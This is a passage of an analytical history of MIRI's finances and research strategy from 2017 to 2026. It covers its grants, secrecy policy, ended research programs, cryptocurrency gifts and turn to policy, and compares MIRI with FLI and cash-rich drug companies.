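In late 2017 MIRI dropped its earlier ceiling of $3–4 million a year, because it now had work for as many good researchers and engineers as it could find. It expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that it actually spent $3.75 million in 2018 and put much of its "bonus" money into recruiting. It ran eight workshops for computer scientists and paid nine interns about $170,000. It also spent about $300,000 on securing and renovating a new office, and raised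 the salaries of some staff it had been paying well below market rates. In 2019 it spent about $6 million.

MIRI used the windfalls more to expand than to build up reserves. Hiring permanent staff increased its payroll, and it soon depended on its funders again. Its 2017 income would have covered almost three years of spending at that year's rate. By December 2019, MIRI (2019) was asking for another $1 million, which would give it reserves of 1.25 to 1.5 years. It had nearly doubled its research team in two years, and would have 20 people once a new colleague arrived in February.

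### The 2017 research directions

Most of the new staff came to work on a program MIRI had begun in 2017. Modern AI systems mainly learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network in many small steps, each meant to reduce its errors. The finished network may work well without anyone understanding what it computes. MIRI thought that a very capable system built this way would be too opaque to align, and might pursue something other than what its designers had trained it for. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, compared the second problem with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control.

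MIRI wanted another way to build such systems. Soares described the work publicly only in terms of a few themes:

- New low-level foundations for optimization. These would replace gradient descent with something about as widely applicable, but transparent and easier to align from the start.
- Transparent cognition. MIRI wanted to find parts of thinking that people could follow as thinking, without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI.
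- Experiments on alignment problems that were deeper than those people had previously tested in software.

The ideas came from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a forerunner of the program around 2015. Much of the work was programming, and MIRI's staff wrote a lot of their code in Haskell, a language that mathematically minded programmers favor because its strict rules catch many mistakes before a program runs. The staff did not expect to compete with machine learning on speed or efficiency, and Soares warned that the new algorithms would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon.

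The aim was still what MIRI called "deconfusion", which for Soares meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He gave the example of wondering, at age ten, how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused, but a student today can learn concepts that resolve the confusion. Progress toward deconfusion is hard for a funder to monitor. Soares acknowledged that, for the time being, people had to judge the work mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support them.

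The new program could also use additional funding more easily than Agent Foundations, which needed an unusual kind of mathematician whose sense of what to work on closely matched MIRI's. For the new work, MIRI could hire good software engineers from many backgrounds, so it could plausibly tell funders that more money would now produce more research.

MIRI continued Agent Foundations alongside the new work, but its machine learning agenda, which the 2016 grant had also supported, faded within about a year. The agenda's researchers left on good terms for other projects, and MIRI found its problems less obviously tractable than those in its other programs. Open Philanthropy's grants were general support, so MIRI could end that agenda and start the new one without a funder's approval. The favorable review in 2017 concerned a published theorem from Agent Foundations, but the renewed grant could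 pay for research that the reviewer had never seen.

Soares gave outsiders one clue about the private research, writing that people who weren't excited about logical induction or MIRI's decision theory probably wouldn't be excited about the new work either. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisors presumably fell into that group.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

MIRI had been holding back more of its results since early 2017. In November 2018 Soares announced a general policy of keeping most results internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

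The main reason for keeping the research private was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares gave the example of interval arithmetic, which returns a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. It keeps users from underestimating their errors but doesn't make computers any faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. Probability theory was a less clear case, because a programmer can build a system that recognizes cats without thinking much about probability, yet the theory was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which of these a new insight would resemble, so he favored delaying publication, perhaps for a very long time.

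Soares also believed that secrecy would speed up the research. Several researchers, including Soares, had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at MIRI's closed retreats. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders gained much from them. He compared MIRI's notes to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which recorded his many electromagnetic discoveries in hundreds of pages of descriptions and diagrams. Other scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations.

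Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and would get less scientific feedback from outside. It would also find it harder to raise money, because prospective donors would have less evidence about whether the work deserved support. He said these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. The policy now seemed workable because MIRI cared less about outreach than before and was less constrained by funding.

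Besides affecting the size of the program, the money allowed MIRI to stop providing some of the evidence that funders would normally use to judge it. Soares told potential recruits that they could pursue research they found compelling without worrying about grant proposals.

The argument that publishing could spread dangerous insights is reasonable, but it applies mainly if the research succeeds, since a program that discovers nothing important has nothing dangerous to publish. Outside evaluation matters most when a program is failing and its researchers haven't noticed. A funder who accepts the secrecy therefore lowers the risk of spreading dangerous insights but takes longer to detect failure. That may be a good trade when success is likely, but Open Philanthropy had never thought success was likely.

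MIRI also lost a measure of its own progress. Scott Garrabrant, who led Agent Foundations, had been publishing yearly predictions and scores for MIRI's public research, from 1 for limited progress to 5 for sizable progress. In its reviews of 2017 and 2018, MIRI reported these scores:

| Area of Agent Foundations | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Predicted for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
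| Embedded world-models (how an agent models a world that contains it) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Robust delegation (how an agent can trust a successor) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Subsystem alignment (how to keep parts of a system from pursuing their own goals) | – | – | 2 | 2 |

The scores for 2018 look poor, but MIRI warned that they did not represent its overall progress, because more of its research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected. Outsiders could not tell whether the work had slowed or was just being kept private. MIRI decided not to publish predictions for 2019 because it could not easily foresee what it would disclose.

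Private research could still be reviewed confidentially, as logical induction was in 2016. Open Philanthropy may have seen private material later as well, but its write-ups of the next two grants don't describe any such review.

### A committee sets the grants

In 2019 Open Philanthropy changed how it decided on grants to MIRI and several other organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Until then a single program officer had recommended the amount. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) describes the small group of staff and trusted outside advisors that took over this role. The members read material from each organization and met to discuss it. Each member then proposed how to divide a set budget among the grantees, and could save part of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals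 to set the final grants.

It chose an average over a majority vote or a consensus to leave room for individual judgment. Suppose five members vote to give an organization $0, $0, $1 million, $2 million and $12 million. The median vote is $1 million, but the organization receives the average, $3 million, which is more than four of the five members wanted to give. Even if those four lost faith in the organization and voted for $0, it would still receive $2.4 million because of the fifth member's vote. A skeptic can't pull the average down to the same extent, since nobody can vote for less than zero.

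This can be a sensible rule for long-shot research. If one member understands something the others have missed, taking the median would discard that view, and unusual projects would rarely get funded. But the rule also makes it hard for a committee to end its support, because one committed member can keep a grant going. Members were also comparing MIRI with other grantees under a fixed budget, so MIRI's share could rise because the alternatives looked weak or the budget grew, without any good news about its research.

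Open Philanthropy published the totals for MIRI but not the votes, so outsiders can't check whether one enthusiast mattered this much. For the February 2019 grant, which eventually came to $2.65 million over two years, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before and that the committee had set the figure. It gave the same explanation, in a notice only a few sentences long, for the 2020 grant, which was nearly three times as large at $7.7 million over two years.

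The new grant also took Open Philanthropy past its usual limit of half an organization's funding. Together with the remaining money from 2019, it came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of what MIRI expected to spend in 2020 and 2021. (Open Philanthropy had planned to fund $1.46 million of the grant through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. It later abandoned the partnership, but other funders covered the money and MIRI received the same amount.)

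Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had struggled to understand each grantee's strengths, weaknesses and impact well enough, given how much of their funding it provided. It sensed that it was not providing "the level of accountability, oversight and vetting that we ideally would like to". The committee was partly meant to improve this by making more people responsible for each decision.

Open Philanthropy added that individual donors sometimes seemed to think it had investigated these organizations more deeply than it had. This weakens the idea that MIRI's other donors provided a second check. Their willingness to pay for half the budget partly reassured Open Philanthropy, but some of them may have been reassured by its involvement. The new program had no published research for either to evaluate.

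Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022 and gave its role to two of its grantmaking teams.

### The program ends

MIRI's leaders had been recording their disappointment for some time. In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress on the new directions steady and significant but considerably slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of software development. In December 2019, Soares said he felt less confused every week. For example, he had realized that a single branch of mathematics, order theory, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. But he was "disappointed" by how much time he had spent clearing up his own thinking, since he had expected exciting results sooner. He still thought the program was on a productive track and expected better results before too long.

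Open Philanthropy awarded its largest grant two months later, in February 2020. MIRI announced the end of the program that December.

| Year | MIRI's total spending | New award from Open Philanthropy | How MIRI's leaders described the 2017 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Just under $2.1 million | $3.75 million over three years | A new program, with most details private |
| 2018 | $3.75 million | $150,000 for a retraining program | Steady progress, but slower than they would have liked |
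| 2019 | About $6 million | $2.65 million over two years | Slower than expected and disappointing so far, but on a productive track |
| 2020 | Slightly above $7.4 million | $7.7 million over two years | "Largely failed" |

The spending figures include all of MIRI's work, so they overstate the cost of this program. Still, total spending rose every year as the leaders' own descriptions of the program became less favorable.

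In the announcement, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was simply very hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Only a flaw in the theory would count strongly against trying the approach again. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory.

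They stopped partly because time was limited. Soares thought alignment researchers had to finish before someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. He thought it was better to give up on a project that was moving too slowly and look for one that could still affect how people built the first AGI systems.

The stopping model from the first section shows why this can end a program that may well be sound. With the earlier numbers, the stopping threshold was 0.20. Suppose that a success would now have only a 40% chance of arriving in time to be useful. The expected value of a success drops from $100 million to $40 million, and the threshold rises to

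5 / (0.25 × 40) = 0.50

Someone who still gave the theory a 30% chance of being sound would now stop, even though they had learned nothing new against it.

The deadline also made the researchers' time more valuable. MIRI said that time spent rescuing the program was time it could not spend finding a better plan. It did not say that it was short of money. A windfall can make another year of research easier to afford, but it does not make that year less valuable to researchers who believe they have few left. This is probably the main reason MIRI's ample funding did not keep the program going longer.

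MIRI thought its working conditions had also helped. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many of its researchers moved together to quieter, more rural places. They reported shorter feedback cycles, more experiments on the most important questions, and more changes of direction as a result. MIRI considered the decision to leave its 2017 research directions the biggest of these changes.

Some of the program's staff left MIRI because its new direction didn't suit their skills. Others stayed to try to rescue parts of the work, and others moved on to different experiments. Agent Foundations continued. No single successor to the program was ready, and MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from other groups. They considered hosting several approaches, exploring for a while before committing to an entirely new one, or pursuing some of the old ideas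 in a different form.

The end of the program did not save much money, at least at first. MIRI expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, about as much as in 2020. It had received or secured about $6.4 million from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other contributors during 2020, and it decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser. It preferred to make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. (The large cryptocurrency gifts of 2021 came after this decision.)

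### Two readings of the ending

These events can be read as a failure of review. Open Philanthropy had doubted MIRI's research since 2016 and had warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support without a stronger case. It then increased that support several times over to fund a program whose results almost nobody outside MIRI could examine. It made its last big award shortly after the program's leader had publicly expressed disappointment. Open Philanthropy admitted that it wasn't supervising its grantees as closely as it wanted to, and its published reasons for the 2019 and 2020 grants included no new assessment of the research.

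Much of this is hard to dispute, but a better review might not have ended the program sooner. In early 2020 the people who knew the work best still expected good results before long. To recommend ending the program, a reviewer with full access would have had to be more pessimistic than they were about progress that Soares himself could describe only in very abstract terms. Even a refusal would not have stopped the work immediately, because MIRI had enough in reserve to continue at its planned size into 2021 if it reached its fundraising goal. Open Philanthropy could certainly have kept the program smaller. Its support covered most of MIRI's planned growth, so it probably had more influence on how many people worked on the program than on how long they did.

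The other reading is that general support worked as intended. Soares and Yudkowsky could declare the program a failure without losing the money that paid their colleagues, because Open Philanthropy had committed its support through 2021 and had not tied any of it to the 2017 directions. Researchers with a grant for one named project would have had a strong reason to report that it needed a little more time, and so might researchers who had to win over donors every winter. MIRI could instead admit the failure publicly, with unusual frankness, and tell its donors that it had no settled plan.

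The timing supports this reading. The program lasted about a year after December 2019, when Soares first said he was disappointed. Open Philanthropy's grant was not due for renewal until about a year after the researchers stopped. If they had left the decision to the funder, the program would probably have continued for another year, and the funder would still have depended on them to learn how it was going.

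But the freedom that let MIRI's leaders stop the research also let them continue it, as they had since 2017. The outcome depended on two people who were willing to give up on their own ideas and believed they were running out of time. With the same grants, a team that was more confident or thought it had more time could have continued until the money ran out. The public evidence also doesn't show when Soares and Yudkowsky privately lost hope. It could have been a week before the announcement or most of a year before it, and general support looks much better if it was only a week.

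Weak review helps explain how a program that outsiders couldn't evaluate grew so large, while general support helps explain why its leaders could end it a year before anyone else had to decide. General support also meant that they still had most of a year's budget after the program ended.

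## 2021 to 2026: what the cryptocurrency gifts paid for at MIRI

In May 2021 MIRI received two gifts of cryptocurrency worth almost $20 million, more than it had spent in 2019 and 2020 combined. It ran no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025. In the meantime it cut back its alignment research, spent about two years looking for a new plan, turned to policy and public communication, and closed its Agent Foundations team.

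### Two gifts and a spending cap

The larger gift came from the anonymous investor who had given MIRI $1.01 million in Ethereum in 2017. The investor now gave 3,001 MKR, tokens whose holders vote on how to run MakerDAO, which issues a digital currency meant to keep a steady value. The tokens sold for $15,592,829, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). Buterin unexpectedly gave 1,050 ether (Ethereum's currency), worth $4,378,159. Before these gifts, MIRI's largest contribution had been Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million grant in 2020.

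The investor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the larger gift in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the last $5,592,829 only from 2025. The gift had this time restriction but no restriction on its purpose. In its newsletter, MIRI compared the arrangement to a multi-year grant. The timing was similar, but the oversight was not, because MIRI already held all the money and faced no renewal review.

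The gifts cannot be the reason MIRI's 2017 research directions lasted as long as they did, because MIRI had announced the end of that program in December 2020, five months before it received them. If outside money prolonged the program, that money came from Open Philanthropy and the donors of 2017 to 2020. The gifts may have prolonged Agent Foundations, which MIRI supported until 2024.

The cap probably didn't force MIRI to spend less than it wanted. In 2021 MIRI could spend $2.5 million of the capped gift and all of Buterin's $4.4 million, together nearly enough for a normal year. It also had reserves and the rest of Open Philanthropy's grant, which it could spend before the capped money. The cap's main effect was to guarantee that at least $5.6 million would still be there in 2025.

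### Lower spending after a windfall

MIRI hired quickly after the windfalls of 2017, and its spending more than tripled in three years. Spending fell, however, after the much larger windfall of 2021. The table combines figures from MIRI (2024) and MIRI (2025), which give exact amounts only for some years.

| Year | Spending | Reserves at the end of the year | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.7 million, the highest | | Ended the 2017 research directions |
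| 2021 | Between $5.4 and $7.7 million | | Received the two gifts and began to review its strategy |
| 2022 | $5.4 million, the lowest | | Continued the review |
| 2023 | Between $5.4 and $7.7 million | | Turned to policy and communications |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | $16 million (projected) | Closed the Agent Foundations team |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | $10 million (projected, before new donations) | Promoted a book about the danger of superintelligent AI |

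(The figure for 2020 is slightly higher than the one MIRI gave at the end of that year.)

MIRI spent 30% less in 2022 than in 2020, even though it had received its two largest individual gifts in between. The likely reason is that by 2021 it had given up the program it had in 2017, which could use as many good engineers as MIRI could find. Its leaders evidently did not feel obliged to spend the money just because they had it.

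The gifts mostly let MIRI operate without fundraising. From 2021 to 2024 it spent at least $21.8 million, and it still expected to have $16 million at the end of that period. Without the gifts, the same spending would have left it about $4 million short by then, ignoring investment returns. It would have had to raise funds or make cuts well before that, probably while it was still deciding what to do. Soares had told Open Philanthropy in 2016 that he would stop putting extra time into fundraising once MIRI had two years of reserves, and this is roughly what happened. MIRI also cited its reduced research ambitions as a reason it didn't need new donations.

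### Two years without a main program

MIRI re-evaluated its strategy in 2021 and 2022, and had no organization-wide plan for solving alignment during that time. Its leaders thought several research ideas had a slight chance of helping, which was enough for them to want each one funded, at MIRI or elsewhere. They would have committed the whole organization to an idea with a significant chance, as they had in 2017, but knew of none. Meanwhile, MIRI's researchers followed their own interests, and Soares and Yudkowsky spent much of their time publicly explaining why they thought alignment was so hard.

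Based on its published range, MIRI spent between $10.8 and $13.1 million over those two years. Some of this paid for research that continued regardless of the review. In the newsletter that reported the gifts, MIRI also announced what it called a major new result by Scott Garrabrant, "Finite Factored Sets", a mathematical framework for inferring the order of events from statistical patterns. MIRI published this work, which was Agent Foundations research in the older style.

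In 2023 MIRI changed direction because it had concluded that alignment research, its own and the wider field's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. ChatGPT had also made policymakers and the public much more willing to discuss the risk that AI might cause human extinction. MIRI now wanted to explain the danger to a broad audience and get governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. It planned to continue some research but expected to give it a lower priority.

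*MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) announced that MIRI was expanding its communications team and recruiting for a new research team on technical AI governance. This team would work on questions such as whether governments could monitor the computing power that companies use to develop advanced AI. MIRI had therefore begun to replace its alignment research with governance research before it closed the Agent Foundations team.

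### The end of the Agent Foundations team

The team, including Garrabrant and Abram Demski, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. Soares and Yudkowsky had set it up, but they had grown increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. According to *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the senior leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. (A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and administers donations for a project that is not a charity itself.) The leaders decided instead that parting ways made the most sense.

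MIRI had more than two years of reserves, so it did not stop supporting the Agent Foundations team for lack of money. In the newsletter's comments, one reader was surprised that MIRI would not at least sponsor the team. The reader argued that a halt to AI development would buy time, and that someone would have to use that time to solve the problems the team was working on. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that its leaders didn't have enough hope in Agent Foundations in particular to want to keep supporting it themselves, although he thought it was good that the research existed. He added that MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research.

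Agent Foundations persisted for seven years and nine months, from Open Philanthropy's doubts in September 2016 to the team's departure, compared with about a year for the 2017 research directions. The gap is partly because outsiders recorded the first doubt about Agent Foundations while MIRI's leaders still believed in it, but the first public doubt about the later program came from its own leader. Agent Foundations' persistence would be considerably shorter if counted from when MIRI's leaders lost hope in it, but no one recorded a precise date.

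The gifts probably kept the program going for some of its last three years. MIRI's published totals don't separate the team's costs, but a few researchers must have cost little relative to reserves of this size. MIRI's leaders could leave the team alone while they worked out what else to do. If they had needed to cut the budget in 2022, this program would have been an obvious one to end, because they had little hope for it.

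Demski gave his own account six weeks later in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the process that led to the closure, and later on job and grant applications. MIRI's reserves had spared its leaders from fundraising, but he had to look for funding himself. He had not yet secured any, and had set up a Patreon page where individuals could pay him monthly. He said he would much rather get money directly from people who thought his work was important than regularly justify it in grant applications. One commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters to earn a yearly salary, even at the highest level he then offered.

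Demski also disputed Soares's view that secrecy would speed up the research. He thought secrecy slowed research significantly because secret work lacked the feedback that public research gets. He had trouble seeing how secret work could affect the future at all. He recalled that people at MIRI had assumed a good enough discovery would lead to something, but it was unclear to him what that would be. He planned to write more in public and to open some of his research calls to anyone who wanted to listen.

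He had just lost his job when he wrote this, and he had seen only his own part of MIRI's work. But he had been inside the program, still believed in its subject, and had no obvious reason to blame secrecy for its slow progress if he thought secrecy had helped. His view is some evidence that MIRI's privacy, which its funding made possible, hurt the research as well as making it harder for outsiders to evaluate.

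### What happened to the research

Demski expected to continue with Agent Foundations. His main interest was what he calls tiling, which concerns the conditions under which an agent that can modify itself will preserve certain properties, such as those that make it safe. This continues MIRI's earlier work on reflective reasoning. He also hoped that knowing these conditions would help people understand when they can justifiably trust an AI system.

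The other members tried to find support too. One commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* had drafted an open letter against the closure but changed their mind after talking with the team. The commenter decided that the researchers would be better off at their own institution, raising their own money and controlling their own budget, than at an organization with little hope for their work. Another commenter thought a separate group might win over funders who disagreed with MIRI's politics.

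Setting up the separate institution proved difficult. According to a participant in the same discussion, a group called AFFINE (the Agent Foundations Field Network) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former members but received only relatively small amounts. The researchers still seemed likely to apply for grants individually. So at least some of them meant to continue the work on small or uncertain funding, but they did not move to a new institution as a team.

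Before these applications, funders had given MIRI general support for years and never had to decide how much Agent Foundations alone was worth to them. When the program sought its own funding, it attracted little money. Funders may have shared the doubts of MIRI's leaders. They may also have hesitated because the group had no agreed leader or agenda, or because outsiders had seen only part of its work. A funder who liked the research would have found it easier to support an existing team than several individuals who had just lost their employer.

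### Raising money for the new strategy

Near the end of 2024, MIRI dropped a plan to hold its first fundraiser since 2019. It had spent less than expected, and the stocks and bonds that made up most of its reserves had done well, so its $16 million would last just over two years. It still asked people to donate or say whether they might, because it wanted an early sign of how fast it could grow. Its 2019 donors had paid for alignment research, and it did not know how many of them would pay for communications and policy.

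By December 2025 MIRI needed the money more. It expected to end the year with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026. Because it aims to hold two years of spending in reserve, or $16 million, it set a fundraising target of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match the first $1.6 million of donations.

MIRI's planned spending shows how much it had changed. Its middle estimate for 2026 included $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations, and $2.3 million for research. Most of the research money was for governance work, such as drafting an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI mentioned only "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Its main project in 2025 was launching *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares that cost MIRI far more to produce and promote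 than it brought in.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that individual donors gave $1.8 million to the 2025 fundraiser, nearly a third of it on the last day of the year. With the match, the total came to $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. About 350 people and organizations gave. The 155 returning donors provided 62% of the donations, and 195 new donors provided the rest.

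MIRI described this as the strongest fundraiser in its history, but that is true only because of the match. In 2017, at the height of the cryptocurrency market, 358 donors contributed to a fundraiser that raised $2.5 million. MIRI noted that falling cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 might have reduced its donations. Its income from individuals apparently still depended somewhat on a market unrelated to its work.

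Two large donors then more than covered the shortfall. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the target. Soon afterwards MIRI received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune had also paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. MIRI said its reserves had roughly tripled. At the spending it planned for 2026, it could again continue for about three years without anyone's approval, but this time the money was for communications and governance.

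### Whether fundraising would have helped

If MIRI had needed donations in December 2021 or 2022, it would have had to tell donors what the money was for, and it had no plan it believed in. Donors might have asked why it was still paying for the Agent Foundations team, or what its private research had produced since 2018. A large donor could have offered money on condition that someone reviewed that research confidentially, as Open Philanthropy had done in 2016. Any of this might have led MIRI to decide the team's future a year or two earlier.

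MIRI also told the public less about itself while it did not need donations. It published no newsletter between July 2022 and April 2024. Its leaders wrote a good deal elsewhere about the risks of AI, including why Yudkowsky expected disaster, but it was harder for supporters to find out how MIRI spent its money.

When MIRI held a fundraiser in 2025, potential donors asked for a list of its recent work, what each project had cost, and which ones MIRI considered successes or failures. An employee, speaking for himself, replied that MIRI wanted to be free to try unusual projects without justifying each one exhaustively. He suggested that people who preferred to pay for a specific, known product should give less to MIRI. MIRI doesn't have to answer such questions in detail if enough other donors will give anyway.

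Needing to raise money every year might even have prolonged the old research. MIRI's donors had given money for alignment research, and some of them probably valued Agent Foundations more than MIRI's leaders did by then. If MIRI had relied on them every December, it would have had a reason to keep offering them a program it no longer had much hope in. Because it had reserves, it could tell them that the research had gone too slowly and accept that they might leave. This is the best argument that the gifts were useful, and MIRI's open uncertainty about its donors in 2024 suggests that it did risk losing them.

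Former donors provided most of the individual donations in 2025, which makes the risk look smaller in hindsight. But we know only about those who returned. They were also responding to a bestselling book and two years of visible work on the new strategy, neither of which MIRI could have shown them in 2022.

The reserves probably did more to help MIRI be honest than to conceal its failure. In 2020, before the gifts arrived and when it might have expected to need donors again soon, MIRI had admitted that its main program had largely failed. But the reserves let it delay finding a new strategy and deciding about a team whose research the leaders doubted. MIRI could have reduced the harm from these delays without raising any money, for instance by publishing a yearly account of what each program had cost and whether its leaders still believed in it.

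### Buterin and the Future of Life Institute

Buterin gave MIRI much less than he gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, in the same year. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, had sent him half of all its coins without asking so they could advertise the connection. The currency's founder wrote that it would survive as long as Buterin did not sell. By 2021 his coins were worth more than $1 billion on paper.

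*Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest* (Shaurya Malwa, CoinDesk, 2026) gives Buterin's account of what followed. Buterin wanted to get rid of the coins before the price collapsed. He exchanged some for ether and gave $50 million to the charity evaluator GiveWell. He split the remaining coins between CryptoRelief, which funded medical infrastructure in India, and FLI. He expected FLI to get between $10 and $25 million for its half because so few people were buying Shiba Inu. The price fell by 33% after he donated coins (Fortune, 2021), which suggests that his caution was reasonable. But FLI sold its coins for about $500 million, at least 20 times what he had expected and 25 times the combined value of both gifts to MIRI.

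Before the donation, FLI had shown Buterin a roadmap that covered all the major risks, along with projects to promote peace and better public reasoning. In March 2026 he complained publicly that FLI had since made cultural and political action its main method. He feared this approach could lead to authoritarian outcomes. For example, FLI wanted AI models and DNA synthesizers to refuse dangerous requests. Buterin considered such safeguards fragile because people can get around them, and he thought the next step would be to ban open-source AI and help a single company achieve global dominance. But he praised some of FLI's recent work, including a declaration on "pro-human AI" with support from across the political spectrum.

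According to Buterin, FLI said it made the change because AI was progressing rapidly and it needed to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. This is only Buterin's account, since FLI did not immediately reply to Malwa's request for comment. The reasons resemble those MIRI gave for its own turn to policy. MIRI had also described Buterin's 2021 gift as a contribution to its research program, and within about two years it was moving away from research. However, the complaint Malwa reported concerns only FLI.

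The freedom to abandon a failing program without asking donors served MIRI's leaders well, but FLI's case shows that it also lets an organization abandon the work a donor wanted to support. Buterin raised his concerns with FLI several times before he went public, but he had no further payment to withhold. A spending cap like the one on MIRI's larger gift would have slowed FLI's spending without giving him any say in its plans. To have a say, he would have needed to pay in stages, which was hardly practical when he was trying to dispose of coins that might soon be worthless.

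### Cash and weak projects in drug companies

MIRI and FLI are only two organizations, and nobody can observe what they would have done with less money. Drug development allows a larger comparison, because many companies face the same decision and clinical trials give fairly clear results. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) examines whether small companies continue with weak drugs, and whether they do so more when they have plenty of cash. It covers 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing on patients between 1990 and 2002.

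A drug has to pass through three phases of trials. Phase I is small and mainly tests safety, Phase II also tests whether the drug works, and Phase III may involve thousands of patients. In an earlier sample from large companies, these phases cost an average of $15.2 million, $23.5 million and $86.3 million. Guedj and Scharfstein concentrated on the decision to start Phase II, which is worthwhile for the shareholders if

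p × X − I ≥ A

Here p is the probability that Phase II succeeds, X is the value of a success, I is the cost of the trial, and A is what the company could get for the drug if it stopped. Managers may also gain personally from continuing, for instance because their skills are useful only for this drug. If b is the value of that gain, they will want to continue whenever

p × X − I + b ≥ A

The term b can also stand for simple overoptimism, since a manager who overrates the drug acts in the same way.

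Suppose a success is worth $200 million, the trial costs $23.5 million and the drug is worth nothing if the company stops. (Only the cost comes from real trials.) Shareholders would want at least a 12% chance of success. Managers who value continuing at $10 million would accept 7%. If the company has only $5 million in cash, it must raise the other $18.5 million from investors, who will provide it only if the chance is above 9%. If the company has $30 million, the managers can go ahead at 7% without investors. The company's cash therefore removes a check on its managers, much as MIRI's reserves removed the need to persuade donors.

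The study compared 139 drugs from mature companies with 96 from early-stage companies, which had revenues below $30 million and usually one or two drugs in development. It then split the early-stage companies by whether they held more or less than $30 million in cash. The percentages marked "about" in the table are derived from the study's other counts.

| Type of company | Drugs that entered Phase II within two years | Patients whose tumors shrank in Phase II | Phase II drugs that entered Phase III within three years |
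|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 45.3% | 12% | 34.9% |
| Early-stage, less cash | About 51% | Somewhat fewer than for mature companies | About 25% |
| Early-stage, more cash | 75.6% | 4% | 3.2% |

The early-stage companies with more cash took three-quarters of their drugs into Phase II, but only one of those 31 drugs went on to Phase III. Those with less cash behaved much more like mature companies. The model predicts this pattern if managers want to continue for their own reasons and a lack of cash restrains them.

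Guedj and Scharfstein considered whether small, early-stage companies were taking bigger risks for bigger rewards, since a company that hopes for a very valuable drug should accept a lower chance of success. But the early-stage companies' drugs were about as novel as the others, and controlling for novelty and market size hardly changed the difference in how often companies started Phase II. The early-stage companies' drugs that reached the market also earned less, averaging $12.7 million in first-year sales against $99.7 million for mature companies' drugs. That comparison includes only seven drugs from early-stage companies, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if they were taking bigger risks for bigger rewards.

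The evidence is also limited because cash was not assigned to the companies at random, so those with more of it may have differed in other ways. However, if investors had given more money to companies with better drugs, the cash-rich companies should have had better results. The difference in tumor shrinkage between mature and early-stage companies was also not statistically significant in the simplest comparison. And while having less cash can prevent wasteful trials, it can also end promising ones too early. *Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation* describes drug companies that ended development because of financial constraints, including one that gave up a cancer drug in 2009 partly because it was difficult to raise more money.

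MIRI in 2020 looked a little like a cash-rich early-stage company, with good funding, one main program and leaders who had invented it, yet it stopped the program. In the model, managers are reluctant to drop a drug because the company may have to close without it, or because their specialized skills would lose value. MIRI's leaders had less to lose, since their general support would plausibly pay for whatever they tried next. They also believed that time was short.

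MIRI's decision to close Agent Foundations looks more like one made in a mature company, where senior managers choose among several projects without special attachment to any of them. By 2023 neither Soares nor Yudkowsky was regularly doing technical research. They let the team continue while they had no better use for the money, and they closed it the year after MIRI committed to a different strategy. This suggests that a competing use for MIRI's attention and staff did more to end the program than any change in its funding, although the leaders' growing pessimism over the same years could also explain the timing.

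## 2018 to 2026: grant-funded programs that changed course

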